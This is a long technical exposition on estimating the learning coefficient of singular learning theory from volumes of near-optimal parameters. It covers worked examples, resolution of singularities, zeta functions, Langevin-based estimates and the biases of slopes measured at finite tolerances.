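# Measuring the volume of near-optimal parameters to estimate the learning coefficient

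## Loss, volume and the learning coefficient

The learning coefficient measures how fast the volume of a statistical model's near-optimal parameter settings shrinks as their loss is required to be closer to the minimum. It comes from singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed for models in which many different parameter settings give the same predictions. Neural networks are such models, and researchers use the coefficient to compare the complexity of trained networks. They almost always estimate it indirectly, from the average loss along a random walk that starts at the trained network, but there are also several ways to try to measure the volume directly.

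### Parameters, loss and volume

A neural network computes its output from its input and a list w of d adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. The number d ranges from one or two in textbook examples to billions in language models. Each possible w is a point in a d-dimensional space. The loss L(w) measures how badly the network does its task with parameters w. For a language model, the usual loss is the average negative log-probability that the model assigned to the piece of text that actually came next. Training adjusts w to reduce the loss until w settles near a minimum, a point w₀ where the loss is no higher than at any nearby point. The excess loss of any w is L(w) − L(w₀).

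The sublevel volume V(ε) measures how much of parameter space is almost as good as w₀. We use a volume instead of a count because parameters vary continuously. For a region of parameter space that contains w₀ and a tolerance ε > 0, V(ε) is the volume of all points in the region whose excess loss is at most ε. Statisticians usually weight the volume by a prior, a probability distribution over parameters fixed before seeing any data. V(ε) is then the probability that a random draw from the prior has excess loss at most ε. The choice of prior hardly matters here, because any smooth prior that is positive around the minimum changes V(ε) by a roughly constant factor when ε is small.

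### The exponent and its multiplicity

V(ε) goes to zero with ε, and the interesting thing is the rate. If the loss is analytic (equal to its own Taylor series around every point) and the region is bounded, a theorem guarantees that for small ε

V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (log 1/ε)^(m−1).

*Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026), a survey for mathematicians, uses this formula to define the learning coefficient as the exponent λ, a positive rational number. The whole number m, between 1 and d, is its multiplicity, and c is the prefactor. Algebraic geometers encountered λ first and call it the real log canonical threshold (RLCT), and much of the literature still uses that name.

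When m = 1, the logarithm drops out and the prefactor cancels in a ratio of volumes, so two volumes are enough to find the exponent: λ = log[V(aε)/V(ε)] / log a, for any factor a other than 1. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) expresses the same relation in terms of information. Specifying the part of the region that holds the near-optimal parameters takes −log₂ p bits, where p is the share of the region they occupy, and each halving of an already small tolerance adds λ bits. A small λ therefore means that near-optimal parameters are plentiful and easy to specify.

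The ordinary case is a bowl. Let L(w) = ½ wᵀHw, where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, and suppose that it has full rank, so that the loss curves upward in every direction. The points with L(w) ≤ ε fill an ellipsoid whose half-width along the i-th principal axis is √(2ε/hᵢ), where hᵢ is the curvature (the eigenvalue of H) along that axis. Multiplying the half-widths together and then by the volume of the unit ball gives

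V(ε) = (2πε)^(d/2) / (Γ(d/2+1) √det H).

Here Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial, with Γ(k+1) = k! for whole numbers k. The exponent is λ = d/2 and the multiplicity is 1 whatever the curvatures are, because the curvatures affect only the prefactor, through det H. All full-rank minima of one model therefore have the same λ, and only the prefactor can distinguish them.

*From Global to Local* (Hitchcock and Hoogland, 2025) states this law without the factor (2π)^(d/2)/Γ(d/2+1). The omission doesn't affect the exponent, but it makes the calculated volume far too large when d is large. At d = 1,000, the missing factor is about 10⁻⁷³⁵.

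Neural networks do not have such tidy minima. Their minima are typically degenerate, meaning that some eigenvalues of H are zero, so det H = 0 and the formula breaks down. What replaces it depends on how the loss behaves where the curvature vanishes. One can work out the simplest cases by hand, taking each parameter to range from −1 to 1 and ε to be at most 1:

| Loss | V(ε) | λ | m |
|---|---|---|---|
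| w² | 2ε^(1/2) | 1/2 | 1 |
| w⁴ | 2ε^(1/4) | 1/4 | 1 |
| w₁² + w₂² | πε | 1 | 1 |
| w₁² | 4ε^(1/2) | 1/2 | 1 |
| w₁²w₂² | 2ε^(1/2)(log 1/ε + 2) | 1/2 | 2 |
| w₁²w₂⁴ | 8ε^(1/4) − 4ε^(1/2) | 1/4 | 1 |

The loss w⁴ is flatter at the bottom than w². At ε = 0.0001, its near-optimal set is an interval of length 0.2, compared with 0.02 for w², and the ratio between the lengths grows as ε falls. The fourth row has two parameters, but the loss depends only on the first. The near-optimal set is a strip around the line w₁ = 0, and only its width shrinks as ε falls. The second parameter therefore doesn't affect the exponent, and λ is 1/2, compared with 1 for a two-dimensional quadratic bowl.

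*Learning Capacity* (2023) gives a general rule for free directions of this kind. When the loss is quadratic and the remaining directions are truly flat, half the rank of H replaces half the number of parameters. *A note on the learning coefficient of exceptional singularities* (2026) proves a version for curved sets of optimal parameters. If the derivative of the map from parameters to the model's function has the same rank k at every optimal parameter and nearby, then λ = k/2 and m = 1.

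Halving the number of nonzero Hessian eigenvalues gives the wrong exponent for the losses w⁴ and w₁²w₂². Both Hessians are zero at the origin, so this method would give an exponent of zero, as if the loss were constant. *DSLT 1. The RLCT Measures the Effective Dimension of Neural Networks*, an online introduction to the theory, uses this failure to motivate the volume definition. For w₁²w₂², two lines of perfect parameters cross at the origin, and their crossing produces the extra logarithm. λ also need not be a multiple of 1/2 or the reciprocal of a whole number. Watanabe gives an example of a small neural network with three parameters for which λ = 3/4 and m = 1. This λ is half the value of 3/2 for an ordinary three-dimensional bowl.

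### The local version, and whose loss it is

A large network has many minima, and nobody can survey its whole parameter space. Lau and colleagues therefore introduced the local learning coefficient, which is the same exponent with V(ε) restricted to a small ball around one minimum w₀, where no point has a lower loss than w₀. To keep the link with Bayesian statistics, they also require that no point in the ball with the same loss as w₀ be more degenerate than w₀.

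The local and global learning coefficients can differ. For example, the loss (w+1)²(w−1)⁴ is approximately quadratic near w = −1, where the local coefficient is 1/2, and approximately quartic near w = 1, where it is 1/4. As ε shrinks, the region around w = 1 accounts for nearly all of the total volume, so the global coefficient is 1/4. In general, the global coefficient is the smallest local coefficient among the global minima.

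The theory concerns the population loss, which averages over the whole data distribution, but researchers measuring volumes can compute only the training loss Lₙ, which averages over their n examples. Furman and Lau (2024) point out in *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* that the training loss depends on which examples were drawn, so whether a parameter has low loss under Lₙ is partly due to chance.

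The training loss and the population loss can even have different exponents. In *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) state the volume law for any non-negative analytic function, so it also covers the excess training loss around its own minimum when the network is smooth. In linear regression with d parameters and n < d examples, the population loss is quadratic in every direction and has λ = d/2. The examples constrain only n directions, so the training loss has λ = n/2. A perfect measurement of volume under the training loss at very small ε would therefore return n/2.

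### Why statisticians want the exponent

Bayesian statisticians prefer models with lower free energy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that a model, averaged over its prior, gives to the observed data. Watanabe's *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion* (2012) gives the free energy for large n as nLₙ(w₀) + λ log n, up to smaller terms. The first term measures fit and the second penalises complexity. When the loss has an ordinary bowl-shaped minimum, the penalty is (d/2) log n, as in the Bayesian information criterion. For degenerate models, λ replaces d/2. The λ log n term comes from volume, because with n examples one can reliably reject only parameters whose excess loss exceeds roughly 1/n. The share of the prior that survives is V(1/n) ≈ c n^(−λ), and minus its logarithm is λ log n plus a constant. When the model can represent the truth exactly, λ also determines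 the expected error of a Bayesian prediction on fresh data, which is λ/n to leading order. Urdshals and colleagues derive the same λ log n term from data compression, where it is the extra message length needed to describe a good enough model before sending the data.

### From volume to average loss

The indirect method rests on a short calculation. Give every parameter setting the weight e^(−βε), where ε is its excess loss and β > 0 is a number that physicists call the inverse temperature. A large β concentrates the weight near the minimum. All settings with the same excess loss have the same weight, so one can add up the weights by going through the levels of ε. If V(ε) = c ε^λ, the volume between ε and ε + dε is dV = cλ ε^(λ−1) dε. The total weight is

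∫ e^(−βε) dV = cλ ∫ ε^(λ−1) e^(−βε) dε = c Γ(λ+1) β^(−λ),

with both integrals running from zero to infinity. Minus the derivative of the logarithm of this total with respect to β is the weighted mean of ε:

mean excess loss = λ/β.

So the exponent of the volume equals β times an average, which is much easier to estimate than a volume. If m is greater than 1, the same steps give an average of λ/β − (m−1)/(β log β) to leading order. Relative to the first term, the correction shrinks only as 1/log β, so over any practical range of temperatures it will look like a slightly smaller λ.

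The full-rank case is known in physics as the equipartition theorem, under which each quadratic degree of freedom has half a unit of thermal energy. *On the correspondence between thermodynamics and inference* (LaMont and Wiggins, 2017) develops the analogy, in which λ corresponds to a heat capacity. The analogy also explains why the exponents of independent parts add. For a loss such as w₁² + w₂⁴, the total weight is a product of two integrals, so the mean excess losses add and λ = 1/2 + 1/4.

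With real data, one can evaluate only the training loss, and its random deviations from the population loss disturb the average. Watanabe showed that the disturbance stays small if the multiplier β in front of the excess loss is n/log n. (Watanabe writes the factors n and 1/log n separately and calls only 1/log n the inverse temperature.) The mean excess loss, times n, is then λ log n plus a random term of typical size at most √(λ log n / 2) when the model can represent the truth. With a million examples and λ = 100, the random term is about 2% of the main one. The mean excess loss is about 0.0014, which roughly indicates the scale of ε at which the method operates.

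Lau and colleagues turned this into a tool for large networks. Their estimate is

λ̂ = (n / log n) × [average of Lₙ over the samples − Lₙ(w₀)].

The samples come from stochastic-gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD). Starting at the trained network, the algorithm repeatedly takes a small step downhill on the loss of a random batch of examples and adds random noise matched to the step size. If it runs for long enough with small enough steps, the chain of parameter settings should visit each place in proportion to its weight e^(−βε). A quadratic penalty on the distance from w₀ replaces the ball around w₀ and keeps the chain nearby. The estimate of the learning coefficient is the average loss along the chain minus the loss at w₀, multiplied by β.

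This method never computes a volume. The prefactor c cancels, so two minima with the same exponent give the same average loss even if one occupies 10⁷⁰⁰ times as much parameter space as the other.

The theory behind this estimator also has gaps. Lau and colleagues conjecture that a quadratic penalty of the right strength yields the same exponent as the ball. Hitchcock and Hoogland note that the known convergence guarantees for SGLD assume that the gradient does not grow too fast away from the minimum, which is false even for deep linear networks (chains of matrix multiplications with nothing nonlinear between them). The estimates are still close to the true values in such networks. But the true value is usually unknown for an ordinary nonlinear network, so an independent measurement of the volume would be a useful check.

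### What the direct methods need

In high dimensions, V(ε) is too small to measure by drawing parameters from the prior and counting how many fall below the tolerance. For the bowl L = ½|w|² with 1,000 parameters, each uniform between −1 and 1, and ε = 0.01, the formula above gives a near-optimal ball that fills about one part in 10²⁰³⁶ of the cube. In practice, no draw will ever land in the ball, so any workable method has to estimate its volume another way.

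Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, estimate the volume by starting at the trained network and moving in random directions, each time until the loss, or another measure of changed behaviour, passes a cutoff. The distance travelled is the radius r in that direction. The volume is proportional to the average of r^d over all directions, provided that the region is star-shaped, meaning that a straight line from the trained network to any point of the region stays inside it. The directions are sampled independently, so the method needs no Markov chain (a sequence of samples in which each depends on the one before), and there is no need to check whether a chain has run long enough. Scherlis and Belrose wanted to estimate V(ε) itself over a wide range of cutoffs, not its slope or the limiting exponent, but one can still compute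 a slope from volumes at several cutoffs if their errors are small enough.

Nested sampling starts from the whole prior and narrows to the region of low loss. It keeps K random points from the prior and repeatedly replaces the highest-loss point with a new random point of lower loss. Each replacement shrinks the remaining volume by a factor of about e^(−1/K), so we can estimate the volume from the number of replacements. With K = 100, about 470,000 replacements would reach the tiny ball in the example. Drawing the new point is the hard part, because it must come from the prior restricted to parameters below the current loss ceiling. *PolyStan* (2025) writes this restricted distribution as the prior with everything above the ceiling set to zero. In more than a few dimensions, drawing from it normally takes a Markov chain. This need not be a Langevin chain, because the target is flat below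 the ceiling, there is no temperature, and an algorithm can work from loss values alone.

Density-of-states methods, which come from statistical physics, estimate how much volume lies at each level of the loss. This is the dV in the calculation above, and summing it from the lowest loss upward gives V(ε). These methods also normally rely on chains, which move up and down across the loss levels.

If a chain explores its region poorly, the volume estimate will be inaccurate, and the usual error bars will not include this error. *Nested Slice Sampling* (2026), which presents a version of nested sampling for graphics processors, simulates the random shrinkage factors to estimate the uncertainty in the volume. That uncertainty excludes any error from imperfect mixing of the chain, so some experiments require rerunning the whole procedure with different random seeds and starting points.

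## Why the volume follows a power law

When the loss is a monomial (a single product of powers, such as w₁²w₂⁴), we can calculate the volume in a few steps and see where the exponent and the logarithm come from. Every other analytic loss becomes a monomial in suitable coordinates near each optimal parameter, up to a factor that doesn't affect the exponent or the logarithm. To keep the formulas short, we assume the minimum loss is zero, so L is the excess loss.

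### The volume of a monomial

Start with one coordinate u between 0 and 1 and the loss u^a, where the whole number a is the order of vanishing. A change of coordinates stretches some places more than others, so we also need to weight the volume by a density u^k. The loss is at most ε when u ≤ ε^(1/a), so

V(ε) = ∫ u^k du = ε^((k+1)/a) / (k+1),

with the integral running from 0 to ε^(1/a). The exponent is (k+1)/a. A larger a lowers it, because the loss is then flatter near zero. A larger k raises it, because the density then leaves less volume near zero.

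With d coordinates, each coordinate u_j has its own order of vanishing a_j and density exponent k_j, and the loss is the product of the u_j^(a_j). Taking logarithms turns this product into a sum. Suppose we draw each u_j independently with density proportional to u_j^(k_j), and let x_j = a_j log(1/u_j). Then x_j exceeds t with probability e^(−r_j t), where r_j = (k_j+1)/a_j, and the loss is at most ε exactly when x₁ + … + x_d ≥ log(1/ε). V(ε) is therefore a constant times the probability that a sum of independent exponential variables exceeds log(1/ε).

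When log(1/ε) is large, the variable with the smallest r_j usually contributes most of the sum, because its probability of being large decays most slowly. If that smallest value is r, the volume falls as e^(−r log(1/ε)) = ε^r. If m coordinates tie for the smallest value, the sum can be split among them in many ways, which multiplies the volume by a factor of (log 1/ε)^(m−1). So λ is the smallest ratio (k_j+1)/a_j among coordinates with a_j ≠ 0, and m is the number of coordinates with that ratio. *Ideal-Theoretic Strategies for Asymptotic Approximation of Marginal Likelihood Integrals* (Lin, 2010) gives the same rule. For w₁²w₂⁴, the ratios are 1/2 and 1/4, so λ = 1/4 and m = 1.

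### Changing coordinates until the loss is a monomial

Even the simple bowl w₁² + w₂² is not a monomial. Heisuke Hironaka proved in 1964 that a change of coordinates can always make it one, a result known as resolution of singularities. In the form that Lin uses, it concerns a non-constant analytic function near a point where it is zero. There is a map w = g(u), one-to-one away from the zero set, such that near every point over the zero set

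L(g(u)) = A(u) u₁^(a₁)⋯u_d^(a_d) and |det g′(u)| = B(u) |u₁^(k₁)⋯u_d^(k_d)|,

where A and B are never zero. The determinant is the factor by which the map stretches volume, and it supplies the density in the calculation above.

The basic move is a blow-up. In two dimensions it replaces (w₁, w₂) by one coordinate and the ratio of the two, which spreads a single point out into a line of directions. Two sets of coordinates, or charts, are necessary, one for each choice of denominator. For the loss w₁² + w₂⁴, the substitution w₁ = u₁, w₂ = u₁u₂ is enough in one chart. In the other, w₁ = u₁u₂ and w₂ = u₂ give u₂²(u₁² + u₂²), which is still not a monomial, so we blow up again and get two more charts:

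| Coordinates | Loss | Stretching factor | Ratios |
|---|---|---|---|
| w₁ = u₁, w₂ = u₁u₂ | u₁²(1 + u₁²u₂⁴) | u₁ | 2/2 |
| w₁ = v₁v₂², w₂ = v₂ | v₂⁴(1 + v₁²) | v₂² | 3/4 |
| w₁ = v₁²v₂, w₂ = v₁v₂ | v₁⁴v₂²(1 + v₂²) | v₁²v₂ | 3/4, 2/2 |

The factors in brackets lie between 1 and 2 when the coordinates are at most 1 in absolute value, so they change the volume only by a bounded factor. The smallest ratio is 3/4, and no chart has two coordinates with that ratio. So λ = 3/4 and m = 1, which agrees with the sum 1/2 + 1/4 for the two independent parts.

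A closed and bounded region needs only finitely many charts, and V(ε) is the sum of their contributions. As ε falls, the charts with the smallest exponent dominate the sum, and among those, the ones with the most ties dominate. This is why λ is rational and m is at most d. *Recent Advances in Algebraic Geometry and Bayesian Statistics* (2022) notes that a loss has infinitely many resolutions, all of which give the same λ and m. They must agree because V(ε) does not depend on the coordinates used to compute it.

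The shape of the parameter region can affect the exponent if an optimal parameter lies on the region's boundary. Lin gives the example of the loss xy² near the origin. The exponent is 2/3 in the wedge 0 ≤ x ≤ y but 1/2 in the wedge 0 ≤ y ≤ x, because only the second wedge has the line y = 0 as an edge. The loss is zero on that line and grows as y² away from it.

Hironaka's theorem guarantees a resolution but rarely helps anyone compute λ for a real network. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) calls the explicit computation "notoriously difficult and generally impractical". The rank r of the Hessian at the minimum does give bounds. Each of the r curved directions contributes 1/2. In the remaining d − r directions the loss grows at least as slowly as a fourth power, because a cubic term would make it negative on one side, so each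 contributes at most 1/4. Hence

r/2 ≤ λ ≤ (d + r)/4.

*A note on the learning coefficient of exceptional singularities* uses the upper bound to show that λ falls below its usual value wherever the map from parameters to functions loses rank in a way the network's symmetries do not explain. The bounds are wide for large networks. With a million parameters and a Hessian of rank 10,000, λ could be anywhere from 5,000 to 252,500. λ can also be far below the upper bound. The same note considers a two-parameter network that computes b(ax)^r from a single input x, where r is now the power in the activation function and is at least 2. If the target function is zero, λ = 1/(2r), which approaches zero as r increases.

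### The zeta function

Watanabe defines λ and m through the zeta function of the loss,

ζ(z) = ∫ L(w)^z φ(w) dw,

where φ is the prior and z is a complex number. Grouping parameters by their loss turns this into ∫ ε^z dV(ε). If V(ε) = c ε^λ for ε up to 1, then

ζ(z) = cλ ∫ ε^(z+λ−1) dε = cλ/(z + λ),

with the integral running from 0 to 1. The integral converges only when the real part of z exceeds −λ, but the fraction on the right extends the function to every complex z except −λ, where it becomes infinite. Such a point is a pole. An extra factor of (log 1/ε)^(m−1) in V changes the leading behaviour to 1/(z + λ)^m, a pole of order m. In general, the largest pole of ζ is at −λ and its order is m.

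The resolution gives the same poles chart by chart. Each coordinate of a monomial contributes a factor ∫ u^(az+k) du = 1/(az + k + 1), which has a pole at −(k+1)/a. When several coordinates have the same pole, the product of their factors has a pole of higher order there. *Review and Prospect of Algebraic Research in Equivalent Framework between Statistical Mechanics* (2024) also explains a proof that doesn't use resolution. It uses a differential operator that lowers the power of the loss by one and multiplies the result by a polynomial in z, called the Bernstein–Sato polynomial. For L = w², differentiating L^(z+1) twice gives (2z+2)(2z+1)L^z, and the larger root of the polynomial is −1/2 = −λ.

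We can also describe λ without continuing the function, because the integral of L^(−s) near the minimum is finite when s < λ and infinite when s ≥ λ. *Singular leaning coefficients and efficiency in learning theory* (2025) defines the threshold as this cutoff.

The other poles matter too. Lin shows that the volume density dV/dε, the zeta function and the total weight ∫ e^(−βL) φ dw from the Langevin calculation are integral transforms of one another, so each determines the small-scale expansion of the others. After integration, the full expansion of the volume is a sum of terms

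b ε^α (log 1/ε)^(i−1), with i between 1 and d.

The exponents α are positive rational numbers, and the same exponent can appear with several powers of the logarithm. The law V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (log 1/ε)^(m−1) keeps only the largest term.

### How the logarithm biases a fitted slope

The loss L = w₁²w₂² on the square [−1, 1]² shows how much the smaller terms can matter. Let δ = √ε, so that L ≤ ε means |w₁w₂| ≤ δ. By symmetry we need only the quarter where both parameters are positive. For w₁ ≤ δ, every w₂ up to 1 qualifies, which contributes an area of δ. For w₁ between δ and 1, w₂ can go up to δ/w₁, which contributes ∫ δ/w₁ dw₁ = δ log(1/δ). The four quarters together give

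V = 4δ(1 + log 1/δ) = 2ε^(1/2) log(1/ε) + 4ε^(1/2).

So λ = 1/2 and m = 2. The zeta function gives the same values. With a uniform density of 1, it is the square of ∫|w|^(2z) dw = 2/(2z+1). This square equals 1/(z + 1/2)², which has a pole of order 2 at z = −1/2.

Now suppose that someone measures these volumes without any error, plots log V against log ε and reads off the slope. Differentiating the formula gives

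λ(ε) = ½ · log(1/δ) / (1 + log(1/δ)).

This finite-scale exponent is 0.41 at ε = 10⁻⁴ and only 0.47 at ε = 10⁻¹². A line through the exact volumes at 10⁻² and 10⁻⁶ also has a slope of 0.41. The exponent comes within 1% of the true value only when ε falls to about 10⁻⁸⁶. In double-precision arithmetic, the rounding error of a loss near 1 is about 10⁻¹⁶, so nobody could measure the slope at that scale.

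For general m, the slope is approximately λ − (m−1)/log(1/ε). The Langevin estimate has the same leading bias, so its agreement with a volume slope does not rule the bias out. (Widely differing curvatures can also change the slope, even when m = 1.)

If m is known, one can correct for most of the bias. Adding 1/log(1/ε) to the slopes in the example gives 0.519 at ε = 10⁻⁴ and 0.502 at 10⁻¹². The correction slightly overshoots because of the second term in V, which has the same power of ε but no logarithm.

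More parameters do not necessarily make the bias negligible. Suppose the loss is a sum of 500 independent terms of the form w₁²w₂², each with its own two parameters. Lin shows that when independent losses are added, their exponents add and so do their values of m − 1, so this loss has λ = 250 and m = 501. At ε = 10⁻⁴, a typical pair has an excess loss of about 2 × 10⁻⁷, and the slope for a single pair at that loss is about 0.44. The total slope is therefore about 220, which is 12% too low. The bias would be much smaller in a network with one large m − 1 and an even larger λ, but a single slope is not enough to tell which case applies.

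### What volumes alone determine

In principle, the volumes contain both λ and m, and more. Grulha (2026), in *On the divisorial geometry of volume asymptotics of sublevel sets*, proves that the full expansion of V determines all the poles of the zeta function, and gives a recursive procedure for finding them. In the complex setting of the theorem, V behaves as ε^(2λ) rather than ε^λ, so the first step is

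λ₁ = ½ lim log V(ε) / log ε.

The multiplicity is then the only whole number p for which V(ε) / (ε^(2λ₁) |log ε|^(p−1)) has a finite, nonzero limit, and this limit is the coefficient. Subtracting the resulting term from V(ε) and applying the same steps to the remainder gives the next exponent.

The expansion that Grulha assumes has only one power of the logarithm for each exponent, which is too restrictive. For w₁²w₂², subtracting the leading term 2ε^(1/2) log(1/ε) from the volume leaves 4ε^(1/2), which has the same exponent. The procedure can be repaired because the terms still have a strict order of size, first by exponent and then by power of the logarithm, so one can subtract them one at a time. The argument uses nothing else about the complex numbers, and Lin's expansion has the required form, so the repaired procedure also works for real losses.

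However, it is impractical for processing measurements because every step needs a limit. One of Grulha's examples, x⁴ + x²y³ + y⁷, has a volume whose first two terms are multiples of ε^(5/6) and ε^(6/7). The exponents differ by only 1/42, so going from ε = 1 to ε = 10⁻¹² reduces the second term relative to the first by a factor of only about two. A factor of 100 would require ε = 10⁻⁸⁴. With even a small error in each measured volume, many pairs of exponents would fit equally well.

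The volume V also does not determine the resolution. Further blow-ups can add ratios to the list without changing V, and contributions from different charts can cancel. Grulha therefore distinguishes the candidate exponents that a resolution gives from the "visible" ones that appear in V.

### Real and complex thresholds

Grulha's theorem concerns functions of complex variables, and its thresholds are not learning coefficients. Part of the difference is convention. For f(w) = w, the set where |f| < ε is a disc of area πε² over the complex numbers, and the usual definition halves the exponent 2 to give a threshold of 1. Over the real numbers, the set is an interval of length 2ε, so the exponent and threshold are both 1. A loss is typically a square or a sum of squares, and squaring f halves the real exponent to λ = 1/2. Lin and *A note on the learning coefficient of exceptional singularities*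 both state thresholds for the functions inside the squares, and these thresholds equal 2λ. Grulha converts to the learning-theory convention by halving the complex threshold, which is correct for the loss f² if the real and complex thresholds of f agree.

The real and complex log canonical thresholds often differ. Both are the smallest ratio (k+1)/a over the pieces of a resolution, but the real threshold is taken only over pieces that contain real points, so it is never smaller than the complex one. Jaudon (2026), in *Real log canonical thresholds and real log canonical thresholds with signs*, gives the example x² + y² + z². Blowing up the origin produces one piece with ratio 3/2, and the rest of the complex zero set, which is a cone, is another piece with ratio 1. The function's only real zero is the origin, so the second piece has no real points. The real threshold is therefore 3/2, while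 the complex threshold is 1.

The gap between the real and complex thresholds can be large in high dimensions. Saito (2007) points out in *On real log canonical thresholds* that the complex threshold of a single function is never greater than 1, while a quadratic bowl in n real parameters has real threshold n/2. With 1,000 parameters, the bowl's complex threshold is 1 and its real threshold is 500. Even when the thresholds agree, the multiplicities can differ. The function w₁² + w₂² has threshold 1 in both settings, but over the complex numbers it factors into (w₁ + iw₂)(w₁ − iw₂), whose zero lines cross and produce a logarithm in the volume. The real volume is πε, which has no logarithm.

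### Losses that are not analytic

Hironaka's theorem does not extend to all smooth functions, as *Analytic continuation of local zeta functions to a slit complex plane* (Kamimoto, Mizuno and Nose, 2026) emphasises. One of the paper's examples is e^(−1/|w|^α), set to zero at w = 0, where α > 0. Its derivatives of every order exist and are zero at the origin, so its Taylor series there is zero although the function is not. The volume is V(ε) = 2(log 1/ε)^(−1/α), which shrinks more slowly than any positive power of ε. The true exponent is therefore zero, but the slope of log V against log ε at a finite tolerance is 1/(α log(1/ε)). For α = 1 and ε = 10⁻⁴ this slope is 0.11, which one could easily mistake for a small positive learning coefficient.

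In other cases the volume still has a power-law exponent, but the multiplicity is not a whole number. *Non-polar singularities of local zeta functions in some smooth case* (Kamimoto and Nose, 2018) studies a family of functions that includes y² + e^(−1/x²). Near z = −1/2, this function's zeta function grows as (z + 1/2)^(−1/2), so the singularity is not a pole. The corresponding volume is about 4ε^(1/2)/(log 1/ε)^(1/2), as if m were 1/2. *Resolution of singularities for C^∞ functions and meromorphy of local zeta functions* (2022) reports that very few properties of these singularities are known.

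Whether a neural network's loss is analytic depends on the activation function. Smooth activations such as tanh are analytic, and so are the usual loss functions. The ReLU activation, max(0, x), is not analytic at zero. But with a finite training set, polynomial inequalities in the weights divide parameter space into finitely many pieces according to which neurons are active on which examples, and the training loss is analytic on each piece. Lin's theorem allows regions with boundaries of this kind, so we can apply it to each piece of a bounded region and add the volumes. The training loss of a ReLU network therefore also has a rational exponent, which is zero if the loss is minimal throughout some piece of positive volume. The argument does not cover the population loss, because averaging over infinitely many possible inputs can require infinitely many pieces.

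## The exponent at a finite loss tolerance, and the constant in front

The learning coefficient λ is a limit as ε → 0, but anyone who measures volumes has to stop at some positive ε. There one can measure only the finite-scale exponent

λ(ε) = d log V / d log ε,

which is the slope of log V against log ε at that tolerance. Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability*, define it by simply leaving out the limit. It is easy to confuse λ(ε) with λ, which does not depend on the tolerance, or with the volume V(ε), which also depends on the prefactor c.

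In practice, the slope comes from the ratio of two volumes. At finite tolerances, this ratio gives only the average of λ(ε) between the two tolerances, which may not be close to the limiting slope λ. Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025), in *Almost Bayesian*, interpret the limiting slope as a fractal dimension.

### A slope that changes with the tolerance

The loss L = ½(w₁² + 10⁻⁶w₂²) on the square [−1, 1]² has positive curvature in both directions, so λ = 1. Without the square's boundary, the points with loss at most ε would fill an ellipse with half-widths √(2ε) and 1,000√(2ε). When ε is above 5×10⁻⁷, the second half-width exceeds 1, and the part of the ellipse inside the square is nearly a strip of length 2 and width 2√(2ε). Its area is about 4√(2ε), so the slope of log area against log ε is about 1/2. Below 5×10⁻⁷, the whole ellipse fits, the area is 2,000πε, and the slope is exactly 1.

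| ε | V(ε) | λ(ε) |
|---|---|---|
| 5×10⁻⁵ | 0.0399 | 0.502 |
| 5×10⁻⁶ | 0.0124 | 0.517 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.00514 | 0.611 |
| 5×10⁻⁷ | 0.00314 | 1 |
| 10⁻⁷ | 0.000628 | 1 |

Someone who measured the volume only at loss tolerances above 10⁻⁵ would find a steady slope of 1/2 over several orders of magnitude and conclude that the second parameter is free. The slope between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁷, which lie on either side of the change, is 0.73, and this matches neither regime's exponent. With n examples, one can detect an excess loss of about 1/n, so it would take about two million examples to notice the second parameter.

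Bushnaq and colleagues give a one-parameter example, L = c²w² + w⁴, where c is a small number, not the prefactor. The slope is 1/4 at large ε, where the quartic term dominates and V ≈ 2ε^(1/4), and 1/2 at small ε, where the quadratic term dominates and V ≈ 2√ε/c. The slope changes around ε = c⁴ (the paper misprints this as c^(1/4)), because both terms equal c⁴ at w = c. The slope at that point is 1/3.

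In both examples the slope rises as ε falls, but for the earlier loss (w+1)²(w−1)⁴ it falls. Measured over the whole line, that slope approaches 1/4 from above as the region around the quartic minimum comes to account for most of the volume. The slope at a single ε is therefore, in general, neither an upper nor a lower bound on λ.

### Many directions with different curvatures

A large network can have thousands of directions like w₂, each of which starts to count at a different tolerance. Suppose that the loss is ½Σhᵢwᵢ² and the prior is Gaussian with standard deviation σ in every direction. If we weight parameters by the prior times e^(−βε), as in the Langevin calculation, direction i has a mean excess loss of ½hᵢ/(βhᵢ + 1/σ²). Adding these up and multiplying by β gives

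½ Σ βhᵢ / (βhᵢ + 1/σ²).

When there are many constrained directions, this also closely approximates λ(ε), with ε equal to the mean excess loss, because nearly all the samples then have almost the same excess loss. At that loss, the growth of V balances the decay of e^(−βε), so d log V/dε = β, and multiplying by ε gives the slope λ(ε).

A direction contributes almost 1/2 if its curvature is far above 1/(βσ²) and almost nothing if it is far below. So λ(ε) is roughly half the number of directions that the loss constrains more tightly than the prior does. For example, take σ = 1 and 10,000 curvatures spread evenly on a logarithmic scale between 1 and 10⁻¹⁰, so that λ = 5,000:

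| β | ε | λ(ε) |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁴ | 0.2 | 2,000 |
| 10⁶ | 0.003 | 3,000 |
| 10⁸ | 4×10⁻⁵ | 4,000 |
| 10¹⁰ | 5×10⁻⁷ | 4,850 |
| 10¹² | 5×10⁻⁹ | 5,000 |

The slope does not level off until the tolerance is small enough to constrain the flattest direction. Until then, it rises by about 500 for every tenfold increase in β.

Some trained networks seem to have curvatures like these. Bauer, Bialek and colleagues (2025), in *Optimization and variability can coexist*, studied ResNet20, an image classifier with about 270,000 parameters, which they trained to 100% accuracy on the CIFAR-10 images. They computed eigenvalues of the Fisher information matrix, which equals the Hessian when the network's predicted probabilities match the data exactly. Apart from about ten large eigenvalues, one for each image class, the density of eigenvalues was close to 1/h, which means each factor of ten in h contained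 roughly the same number of eigenvalues. They saw "no obvious limit" to how small the eigenvalues could be. This pattern emerged during training and depended on the task. When they shuffled the labels, training instead increased the number of moderate and large eigenvalues. Their calculation used 1,500 images and ten classes, so it could find at most 15,000 nonzero eigenvalues. We therefore can't use it to determine where the spectrum ends or what λ would be.

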